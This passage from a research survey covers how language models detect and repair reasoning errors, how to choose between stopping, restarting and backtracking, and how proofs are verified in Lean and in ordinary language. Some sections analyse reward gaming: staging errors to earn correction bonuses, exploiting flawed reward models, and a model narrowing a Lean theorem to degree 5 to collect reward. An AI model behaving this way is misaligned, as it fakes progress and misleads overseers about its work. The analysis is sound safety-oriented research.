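A scorer that recognises repairs is useful only if the model sometimes repairs its errors. One way to teach this is to include mistakes and their corrections in the training text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Physics of Language Models, Part 2.2*, using artificial word problems for which a program could generate wrong steps. After each wrong step, the text had a marker for going back, followed by the right step. Small models trained on this retry data from the start solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Models first trained on error-free solutions did not get the same benefit from light fine-tuning on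 retry data.

Training a model on corrections of someone else's errors may not prepare it to correct its own. According to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, this was one of two problems that led Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) to develop SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The problem resembles the one with imitation learning, and SCoRe avoids it by having the model correct its own current attempts during training.

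The other problem is behaviour collapse. If training rewards two attempts at the same problem, the easiest strategy may be to make the first attempt as good as possible and then repeat it almost unchanged. Training still rewards the second attempt, even though the model hasn't learned to correct its errors.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. In the first, the reward is for the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore continues to make its usual errors and can improve its reward only by correcting them. In the second stage both attempts earn rewards, and the second gets an additional bonus:

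bonus = λ × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

SCoRe's bonus is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer, negative when it spoils a right one, and zero when nothing changes. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.2 points lower on MATH on its second attempts than on its first. The models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 also got worse when they tried to correct themselves. After SCoRe training, Gemini's second attempts scored 4.4 points higher than its first.

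Models can also learn to reflect without a specific reward for it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained R1-Zero with rewards only for right answers and the required format. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and went back to check earlier steps more often. An attempt is more likely to earn the reward if the model catches its mistakes, so training makes catching them more common. DeepSeek-AI also tried process reward models, but found it hard to define a step or judge it reliably, and worried that the model would exploit flaws in the scores.

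"Emergence" is a slightly misleading word for this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the base model behind R1-Zero already produced such reflections before reinforcement learning. Training seems to have made them more frequent and more useful.

Two methods from 2026 reward recovery more directly. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning* shows the model a correct partial solution followed by a wrong step, along with two possible continuations. One flags the error and fixes it, and the other builds on it. Training makes the first more probable relative to the second. After training on 8,416 such pairs, seven models had average scores 0.1 to 2.3 points higher than after an earlier stage that taught them only to prefer right steps over wrong ones. The comparison favors the correction stage a little, because that stage also gave the models more training.

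Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had a strong language model grade reflections from 0 to 10. The most important criterion was truthfulness, so a reflection lost points for inventing an error in a correct step or approving a wrong one. Reflections also earned points for locating the error precisely, giving a workable correction and including a real check. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and trained it further, first on its own critiques with supervised learning, then with the grades as a reward. Its average accuracy on four tests rose from 58.5% to 65.1%.

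The share of effective reflections rose from 38% to 54%, but Wang and colleagues count every reflection in a correct solution as effective, even a needless check. The share can therefore rise simply because the model solves more problems. The increase doesn't conflict with the earlier finding by Kang and colleagues that most reflections only confirm an answer.

### Could a model learn to make errors so that it can fix them?

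If training rewards corrections, a model might write "12 × 8 = 86" on purpose so that it can correct the 86 a line later. Whether this pays depends on the reward. Suppose the right answer is worth V, each successful correction earns a bonus b, each error costs c, and the model repairs a staged error with probability r. If it would otherwise certainly have solved the problem, staging the error pays on average when

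r × b > c + (1 − r) × V

With V = 1, no penalty for errors and a 95% chance of repair, any bonus above about 0.05 gives the model a reason to stage an error. Models that are best at correcting themselves gain the most from staging. If the penalty for an error is at least as large as the bonus for fixing it, staging never raises the expected reward.

A reward based only on the final answer gives no bonus for correcting an error, so an unnecessary error can only lower the chance of success. This makes it hard to explain R1-Zero's reflections as corrections of errors it made on purpose.

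SCoRe is more vulnerable to models staging errors so that they can correct them. If the first attempt is credited with the rewards for both attempts, two right attempts earn 2, while a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 1 + λ, where λ is the bonus for a correction. Staging an error would then earn more whenever λ is greater than 1. Crediting the bonus only to the second attempt removes this incentive, and the penalty for moving away from the original model's first attempts also discourages staging. In practice, Gemini's first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, so the model had not learned to fail on purpose.

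Wang's truthfulness criterion penalises a model for claiming that a correct step is wrong, but it doesn't catch staged errors, because those steps really are wrong. A reflection that finds, explains and fixes a staged error could get full marks from the judge. To prevent this, the reward would also have to count the original mistake against the model.

In the pairs from *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning*, both continuations start after the same wrong step, so training compares only what comes next and never rewards the model for writing the error. Retry data does train the model to predict wrong steps, but Ye and colleagues found that their models seldom made mistakes on new problems, even after training on many inserted errors. There are usually many possible wrong steps, so a single right one can still be the most probable.

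Another approach rewards each step only for changing an estimate of how well the solution is going. If Φₜ is the estimate after step t, the reward is

Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

Suppose the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the model writes 86, and returns to 0.9 when it corrects the number. The model loses 0.6 in reward for the error and gets 0.6 back for the correction, so the detour adds no net reward. Over a whole solution, the intermediate estimates cancel and only the first and last matter. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) use this idea, called potential-based reward shaping, in *Linking Process to Outcome*. It can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best under the original reward.

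In Zhang's version, Φ is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the solution has not yet entered a state from which it can't reach the right answer. That probability can never rise, so no step gets a positive reward, whether it is a staged correction or a genuine one. Gan's estimate can rise after a repair, so it suits self-correcting text better. Gan and colleagues used the estimate itself as each step's reward, so a correction could get as much reward as any other valid step but no more.

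These calculations all assume that the scorer is right. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on process scores can exploit flaws in the reward model, and Zhang and colleagues saw rewards continue to rise while accuracy fell. If a reward model penalizes an error too little and rewards the words "wait, that's wrong" too much, a model can get more reward by staging an error and then correcting it, even under a rule designed to prevent this. None of these results clearly shows a model doing this, but few of the experiments looked for it. A direct test would take problems the model could already solve and compare how often it makes a first error before and after training.

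## When is it better to stop, restart or backtrack?

Training can make a model more likely to repair its errors, but the model or the software around it still has to choose what to do when it detects a possible error. The best choice depends on how likely each option is to produce a right answer, how much computation it uses, and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### When an answer is worth the risk

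Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and stopping without an answer scores 0. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, the average score for giving it is

q − L(1 − q)

This is above zero when

q > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, L is 1, and the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If L is 4, it should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 80%. If wrong answers do no harm, L is 0, and the model should always answer, even if it has to guess. A training reward that counts only right answers sets L to 0.

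Two more terms make the rule more realistic. Finishing the attempt has a cost c, and a clear report of failure has a value v, because a person can then take over. Continuing pays when

q > (L + c + v) / (1 + L)

With L = 4, c = 0.05 and v = 0.2, the threshold rises from 80% to 85%. Only what happens from this point on affects the threshold, so the tokens a model has already used on an attempt are no reason to finish it.

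*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes test instructions under which the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. For a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points.

Models may not act on a penalty even when they are told about it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. How often the models declined to answer barely changed, although at a penalty of 100, answering is only worthwhile with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then had software decide whether to answer by comparing each model's stated confidence with the threshold for that penalty. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models listed, but every score stayed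 below the zero a model would get by never answering. The rule can't make up for overconfidence. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89%, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 50 points.

Training can make models respond to the target, though an earlier attempt had failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to GRPO, which normally divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts. This removes the size of the penalty. If half the attempts are right and half are wrong, rewards of 1 and −9 become 1 and −1, the same as if the penalty had been −1. The researchers removed the division and scaled down the rewards for high targets, which would otherwise have dominated training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter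 model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy when it did answer rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

### Checking an answer before giving it

A verifier can make answering worthwhile when a model would otherwise do better to stop. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 87% of the time. Suppose also that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L, and stopping scores 0. With L = 4, the model would average −1.0 per attempt if it gave every answer, but 0.54 − 4 × 0.08 = 0.22 if it gave only the accepted answers and otherwise stopped.

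After a rejection, the software could also restart. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending with a right answer after up to N independent attempts:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is right and accepted (0.54 in the example), and s is the chance that it is accepted, whether right or wrong (0.62).

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Average score if L = 4 |
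|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% | 38% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 82% | 12% | 5% | 0.34 |
| No limit | 87% | 13% | 0% | 0.35 |

Restarting can't raise the share of right answers above 87%, because the verifier makes mistakes. Further attempts also don't help once the verifier has accepted an answer. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted answer used 5% to 25% less computation, with almost no change in the success rate.

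The table assumes that every problem is equally hard, which makes restarting look too good. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at 128 problems from the MATH set were right 27% of the time on average. If that rate applied to every problem, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

A rejection is therefore also evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose the model gets half of all problems right 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, with the same verifier and L = 4. A first attempt scores 0.73 on average for an easy problem and −0.63 for a hard one, so it is just worth making, at 0.05 overall. But the verifier rejects 73% of attempts at hard problems and only 17% at easy ones. After one rejection, there is an 81% chance that the problem is hard, and a second attempt would score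 −0.37 on average, so the best policy is to try once and halt if the verifier rejects the answer.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by modelling code generation with imperfect tests. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was three or fewer. When the penalty for accepting a wrong answer was ten times the reward for a right one, the best number was zero for almost all the models of the time. This limit can also apply to more capable models. In Iyengar's later analysis of 17 models on a set of Python problems, wrong programs passed the original tests 1.5% of the time for the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. The verifier's error rate therefore needs to be measured again for each new model.

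Adding more verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine judgments instead of one increased the share of right answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

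A verifier can also do harm by rejecting good work. When Iyengar used a language model to filter a coding agent's only attempt at each task, the share of tasks solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%. That measure counts no answer the same as a wrong answer, which amounts to setting L to zero. The filter could be worth using if L were high enough.

### The cost of stopping at every alarm

Because false alarms accumulate, halting at each one costs more in longer chains. If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, a flawless chain of 50 steps gets through without an alarm with probability

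0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

A system that halts at every alarm would therefore stop about 64% of flawless chains. To stop only 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000 per step.

One way to reduce false alarms is to halt only when a second check agrees. If the two checks make independent mistakes, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.04% per step, and the system stops 2% of flawless chains. But it also misses more real errors. If each check catches 80% of errors, requiring both to agree lowers that to 64%.

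Another remedy is to judge the whole run so far, instead of reacting to each step's score separately. *E-valuator* (2025) combines a verifier's scores into a running statistical test of whether an agent is heading for a wrong result. It flags the run only when the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold, which is set to limit the chance of ever flagging a run that would have succeeded.

The software can also respond to an alarm by redoing only the flagged step instead of halting. In a flawless 50-step chain, false alarms would then add about one extra step on average. This corrects a real error only if the verifier flags the step where the error began.

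### Returning to a step or starting again

Backtracking saves the most work when chains are long. Suppose each step is right 98% of the time and a perfect verifier catches every error immediately. If the model redoes only the wrong step, it needs on average n/p attempts at single steps to finish a chain of n steps, where p is 0.98. If it starts again from the beginning after each error, it needs

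(p⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

For 50 steps, that is 51 attempts with backtracking and 87 with restarts. For 500 steps, it is 510 with backtracking and about 1.2 million with restarts.

Real models lack a perfect verifier and have to learn how to backtrack. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared backtracking with independent attempts at two puzzles. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In Sudoku, the player completes a 9 × 9 grid, which in this study started with only about 20 of its 81 cells filled.

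For each puzzle, the researchers trained small models from scratch in two ways. One kind learned from the full record of a search program, including its dead ends, and then searched in the same way within one long text. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts, which counted as a success if any attempt was right. That scoring assumes a perfect check of finished solutions, which is reasonable for puzzles like these. (The dead ends are not errors, but the choice between going back and starting afresh is the same.)

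With equal computation, backtracking did worse than independent attempts on CountDown and better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues give three reasons:

- **The quality of the search.** The program that produced the CountDown examples solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the backtracking model copied its inefficient habits. Making the model larger did not help. The Sudoku program solved about 97%, which left the model much more room to improve.
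- **Unnecessary text.** The CountDown model wrote out every step of the search, including ones it could have worked out internally. A version trained to skip the last step of each branch solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original. Long texts are also expensive, because the cost of relating each token to all earlier ones grows with the square of the length.
- **Depth.** A CountDown solution takes three operations, so a fresh attempt repeats very little work. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill, and starting again throws away much more.

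The researchers tested the third reason by changing the puzzles. When they joined two CountDown puzzles so that the second depended on the first, the advantage of independent attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten more Sudoku cells, backtracking lost some of its advantage in the larger of two models, but the result for the smaller model was unclear.

After reinforcement learning, the CountDown backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, more than the program it had learned from. The model trained only on solutions became much better at its first attempt, but its attempts became more alike, so further attempts helped little. These were tiny models playing games, but the results suggest that backtracking did badly on CountDown partly because of what the model had learned to imitate.

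### Keeping failed attempts in view

A model that tries again with its earlier answers in the context could learn from them or repeat them. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared parallel and sequential sampling on competition mathematics and programming in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. In parallel sampling, a model made several attempts without seeing the others, and the software chose one by majority vote or by running tests. In sequential sampling, the model was given one or more of its earlier answers and asked to try again.

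Parallel sampling gave better results than sequential sampling for the same number of attempts. The researchers tested three explanations. Choosing among the sequential answers with the same vote or tests at most narrowed the gap, so selection was not the main cause. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a problem did not lower accuracy, so long context was not the cause either. The best-supported explanation was a lack of exploration. Models reasoned much less when they could see an earlier answer, and their new solutions stayed closer to the old ones. In one sequence, Qwen3-14B repeated a wrong answer (147 instead of 735) with almost the same argument.

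The comparison is somewhat biased towards parallel sampling, because each of its attempts contained more reasoning and so used more computation. But the comparison still gives a reason to discard failed attempts, in addition to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

Sequential sampling caught up for two of three models when the software gave better feedback, reporting failures from all the tests, including ones normally hidden from the model. Unlike a request to try again, a failed test gives the model something specific to fix.

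Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, give a theory of when earlier attempts are useful. They treat possible solutions as a branching tree. After each failed attempt, the model reflects and marks one step as wrong, and each mark makes that step less likely in later attempts.

Marking a wrong step helps more the earlier that step is. If a chain has 40 steps with two options at each, there are about a trillion possible chains. Marking the first step as wrong rules out half of them, while marking the last rules out only one. If reflection reliably finds the earliest error, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain and the number of options at each step, whereas with independent attempts it can grow exponentially with length. But if reflection finds only errors in the second half of the 40-step chain, the chance of choosing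 the right first step does not improve during the first million or so (2²⁰) attempts.

The theory holds even if the model raises a limited number of false alarms and sometimes misses the earliest error. But it assumes that the model never resumes from a point it has already marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues found that real models often return to such points and that these loops account for many of their failures, so the predicted gain is a best case.

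Imperfect step verifiers cause a similar problem, because a model that follows their scores can amplify their errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about those errors, occasionally erasing and rewriting text can prevent this amplification. Backtracking can therefore be useful even when no single score is reliable enough to justify it.

### A million steps without an error

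The most extreme way to discard context is to give the model only one step at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

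Each call to GPT-4.1-mini included the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned one move and the new position, and the software passed both to the next call. Nothing else carried over, so earlier reasoning could not influence later steps.

At each step, the software collected independent answers until one had k more votes than any other. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. For any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The swapped sequence has k more wrong votes than right ones, so its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

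1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, the results are as follows:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per step | Chance of a flawless million-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in about 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in about 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in about 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the lead only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than the model in this example, and Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three. Their system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

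Short steps are essential to the method. If each call produced m moves, only a share pᵐ of the votes would be fully correct, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with m.

If an answer had the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens, the system discarded it and asked again rather than trying to repair it. Short answers were wrong about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 10% for those longer than about 700 tokens. Format errors also tended to accompany confused reasoning. An earlier version of the system had tried to fix format errors, but this let through more steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

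Those cases matter because voting assumes that mistakes are independent. On step 10,241, the system needed 18 rounds to decide. The current position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in several answers the model read the wrong end of one list and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The right answer still won. If it had been less likely than the wrong one, voting would have made the result worse, and one such step could ruin a run of a million steps. When the right answer has a 40% chance of getting each vote, requiring a lead of three votes gives it a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten gives it only a 2% chance.

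The Towers of Hanoi also suits the method unusually well. The researchers put the strategy in the prompt, a short list contains all the information needed for the next step, and each step has one right answer that the software can match exactly. They acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test whether a model could carry out a long plan.

Many dependent chains are harder to divide into steps. In a proof, the hard part may be finding the plan, and two valid next steps may look completely different. Meyerson and colleagues tried having the models split up the problem too, again with voting. This version solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has a known procedure and a single right answer, so this doesn't show that the method works when the model has to discover the steps itself.

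## How are errors handled in proofs?

A proof with even one invalid step doesn't establish its theorem. A calculation can contain an error and still end in the right answer, as when a model wrongly counts 71 pens but writes the correct answer of £162. A proof has no separate final answer that could be right by luck, so a verifier should reject any proof that still contains an error.

When a system is searching for a proof, a failed attempt may contain the right idea and most of the argument, so discarding it can waste good work. A sensible system therefore keeps working on flawed attempts but applies a strict standard before accepting a proof. How strict that standard can be depends on the verifier, which may be a program that checks formal proofs or a language model that reads ordinary mathematical writing.

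### What Lean accepts

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write theorems and proofs as code. A proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands that each change the goal (what is left to prove). The tactics build a complete formal proof, which a small program called the kernel then checks. A faulty tactic may fail to prove a true statement, but the kernel should reject any invalid proof that results.

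The pen problem can be written as the Lean theorem (12 × 8 − 15) × 2 = 162. Suppose the model first tries to show that 12 × 8 = 86 using "decide", a tactic that works out whether a claim is true. Lean rejects the step and reports that the tactic proved the claim false.

Most Lean error messages identify the model's mistake only indirectly. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in rejected Lean code into seven kinds. An unknown identifier, for example, typically means the model invented the name of a theorem. A failed tactic may mean only that this tactic could not prove a true claim. Lean also shows where the check failed, which may not be where the model went wrong. If the model introduces a true but useless lemma (a smaller result meant to help prove the main one), Lean accepts it, and the problem appears only when the model gets stuck later.

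Lean also lets an author leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. Suppose the model claims that 12 × 8 = 86 and writes "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean then accepts the rest of the proof and compiles a theorem that the shop takes £142. This works because "sorry" invokes an axiom that can prove anything, according to Lean's documentation.

Lean still logs a warning about the gap, and the command "#print axioms" shows whether a theorem depends on "sorry", even indirectly. The command matters because the editor's check marks can appear beside a theorem whose own proof is complete but relies on an unfinished lemma, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

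Used properly, "sorry" lets a model test a plan before carrying it out. For example, the model can state three lemmas, put "sorry" in place of each proof, and check that the main theorem follows from them before proving them one at a time. The theorem isn't proved until every "sorry" has been replaced with a proof. If one of the lemmas is false, like 12 × 8 = 86, the plan fails even though the theorem follows from the lemmas.

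### One repair loop

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, built a system that repairs single steps during the search. One model proposes several tactics for the current goal, and Lean tries each of them. When a tactic fails, a second model receives the goal, the failed tactic and Lean's error message, and proposes a replacement. In the pen problem, the loop could run like this:

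1. The first model proposes to show that 12 × 8 = 86.
2. Lean rejects the step and reports that the claim is false.
3. The repair model sees the goal, the step and the message, and proposes 12 × 8 = 96.
4. Lean accepts the new step, and the search continues from there.

Here the system backtracks by a single step. The 86 never enters the proof, so no later step can use it. If the replacement also fails, the system can retry up to a fixed number of times before abandoning that tactic.

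Deng and colleagues tested the system on 1,990 theorems. With five proposals per goal, it proved 29.9% of them without repair, 33.5% with one repair allowed per tactic, and 34.0% with three. The first repair gave most of the benefit at every setting. Nearly all the gain came from repairing shallow failures, where a tactic did not run as intended, and little came from repairing structural errors, such as using one type of object where Lean expected another.

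Repair also takes time that the system could spend on more proposals. With eight proposals per goal and no repair, the system proved 34.8% of the theorems in an average of 200 seconds each. With five proposals and one repair, it proved slightly fewer, 33.5%, in an average of 192 seconds. Repair was clearly the better use of time only when the system made a single proposal per goal, in which case it raised the success rate from 7.1% to 9.0% and added less than a second.

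### Repair or a fresh attempt?

Other systems write a whole proof before Lean checks it. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write proofs and to revise them using Lean's error messages. The table shows the share of 244 competition problems from the miniF2F test that the model solved in at least one attempt.

| Attempts per problem | Fresh attempts only | Up to two repairs per attempt |
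|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| 128 | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| 512 | 91.6% | 92.4% |

For the same number of proofs, two rounds of repair had little or no advantage over fresh attempts. The results with repair are better in every row, but they allow up to three proofs per attempt instead of one. With repair, 32 attempts (up to 96 proofs) reached 90.4%, about the same as 128 attempts without it. Similarly, 128 attempts with repair did about as well as 512 without.

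Results improved when Lin and colleagues allowed five repairs per attempt and gave the model a longer context. It then solved 92.7% of the problems with 32 attempts each, or at most 192 proofs per problem including repairs. With fresh attempts alone, it solved 91.0% at 256 attempts per problem and 92.2% at 8,192. Repair was much less effective without Lean's error messages, so the model was using them and not merely benefiting from another try.

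The number of proofs still understates the computation repair takes, because the model has to read its earlier attempt each time. Based on token counts from Leang and colleagues, one Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt with two repairs produces about three and a half times as many tokens as a fresh attempt. By their estimate, relating each token to earlier ones takes about six times as much computation.

Pythagoras-Prover, a model by Leang and colleagues, relies on restarts. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, it solved 48 with 32 fresh attempts at each problem, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 57 with 32 attempts plus repairs. At roughly equal estimated cost, Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison shows only that restarts can compete with repairs. Leang and colleagues suggest that repair works poorly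 when the first attempt contains an early logical error, because later versions often keep it.

*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison for stronger models. Each of 14 models got 32 fresh attempts at a problem and, separately, one attempt followed by up to 31 repairs, so both policies had the same maximum number of proofs. On 50 miniF2F problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, solving 92% with repair and 86% with fresh attempts. Repair's advantage over fresh attempts averaged 7.7 percentage points across all the models.

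The result was different on 50 problems from miniCTX, where a proof may depend on definitions and lemmas introduced just before it. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86% with repair, 22 percentage points more than with fresh attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did 8 points worse with repair. On average, repair lowered scores by 1.4 points. Klingner and colleagues' conclusion that repair consistently wins is too strong for these results. Each problem is worth 2 points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

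Repair probably works best when an attempt is nearly right and the error message identifies a local fault, while a fresh attempt is better when the whole approach is wrong. Goedel-Prover-V2 combines the two by making several independent attempts and repairing each a few times. A system can also decide case by case. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) describes a program that uses the failed attempts so far to estimate what further attempts would cost and achieve.

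Some errors in Lean code come from the underlying mathematics. *OpenProver* (2026) first finds a proof in ordinary language and then translates it into Lean. If Lean reports errors, the system tries to fix the code, but it can go back to the ordinary-language proof if it finds a flaw there.

### Proofs in ordinary language

A kernel can't check a proof that has no formal version. Rewarding the final answer doesn't help either, because many proof problems have no final answer to compare, and a faulty argument can still reach a right answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a language model as the verifier. The verifier reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Unlike a process reward model, it explains what is wrong, so the model writing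 the proof has specific problems to fix.

At first, training rewarded the verifier for matching the scores that mathematicians had given. The verifier could therefore give a bad proof the right low score while reporting faults that did not exist, and this feedback could send the next revision in the wrong direction. Shao and colleagues then trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on this check too. The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself did the grading.

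The researchers had also noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore made the model review its own proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself, and m is the quality of the model's review, from 0 to 1. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the model gets up to 0.24 for reporting the flaw and 0 for rating the proof correct. A correct proof with an accurate review gets 1. The reward is therefore higher for reporting a flaw than for not reporting it, and much higher for fixing it. A model gains nothing by deliberately writing a flawed proof and then reporting the flaw.

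The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which can differ from honesty. If the verifier misses a flaw and scores the proof 1, a model that reports the flaw as fatal gets 0.76, while one that claims success can get 1.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs, had the verifier analyse each one 64 times, and revised the best using the faults found. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

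Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used a similar loop in the 2026 IMO, with three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model:

1. **Generate.** The three versions wrote 384 proofs of each problem, using eight different prompts.
2. **Verify.** Two of the versions judged every proof eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.
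3. **Refine.** If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the highest-ranked ones, added the verifiers' criticisms, and asked for 192 revised proofs. These joined the earlier ones, and the cycle could continue for up to eight rounds.

The acceptance rule was extremely strict. In a test on 300 proofs, with reference grades from three other language models, the panel accepted about 1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 judgments would have reduced the share of correct proofs rejected to 59%, but increased the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17%.

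Rejecting so many correct proofs is tolerable because the system keeps them in the collection and can improve them, or submit one later if it finds nothing better. Accepting a wrong proof is worse because it ends the search.

Moshkov and colleagues also tested a strict search that saves computation by judging each first-round proof only three times and keeping the best 32. In 44% of the problems that the full system had solved by revising a first-round proof, this search would have discarded the proof that was revised into the accepted one. Human experts graded 14 of the accepted proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct.

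The system scored 30 out of 42 at the IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The panel had accepted proofs of four problems, and official graders gave all four full marks. No proof of the other two had passed, so the system submitted its highest-ranked attempts and got one point out of seven for each. Submitting them made sense because the competition doesn't deduct marks for wrong proofs, but a mathematician planning to build on the results would have been better off if the system had halted on those two problems.

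This success doesn't show that models need a reward for admitting flaws, because Moshkov and colleagues dropped that reward when they trained one of the three versions with reinforcement learning. Much of their system's success came from separate verification.

Repeated verification can miss an error if all the verifiers make the same mistake. One of the 25 proofs that the panel accepted in development had a conclusion that an explicit counterexample refutes, yet all 24 judgments from the three versions gave it full marks. Automatic grades can also be too generous on average. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a language model's grades for DeepSeekMath-V2 on a set of hard proof problems averaged 73.8%, about 12 points above the human rating.

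### Proving an easier statement

Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement given to the checker. If a model can change that statement, it can appear to recover from a failure by proving something easier.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give an example from a task in which a small model had to translate theorems into Lean. The original theorem was about polynomials C₀ + C₁x + … + Cₙxⁿ of any degree n. It said that if

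C₀ + C₁/2 + C₂/3 + … + Cₙ/(n + 1) = 0

then the polynomial equals zero somewhere between 0 and 1. The model found the general version hard to express and fixed the degree at 5. Lean compiled the result, which was enough to earn the part of the training reward that scored the translation. The narrower statement is true, but it says nothing about polynomials of degree 6 or more.

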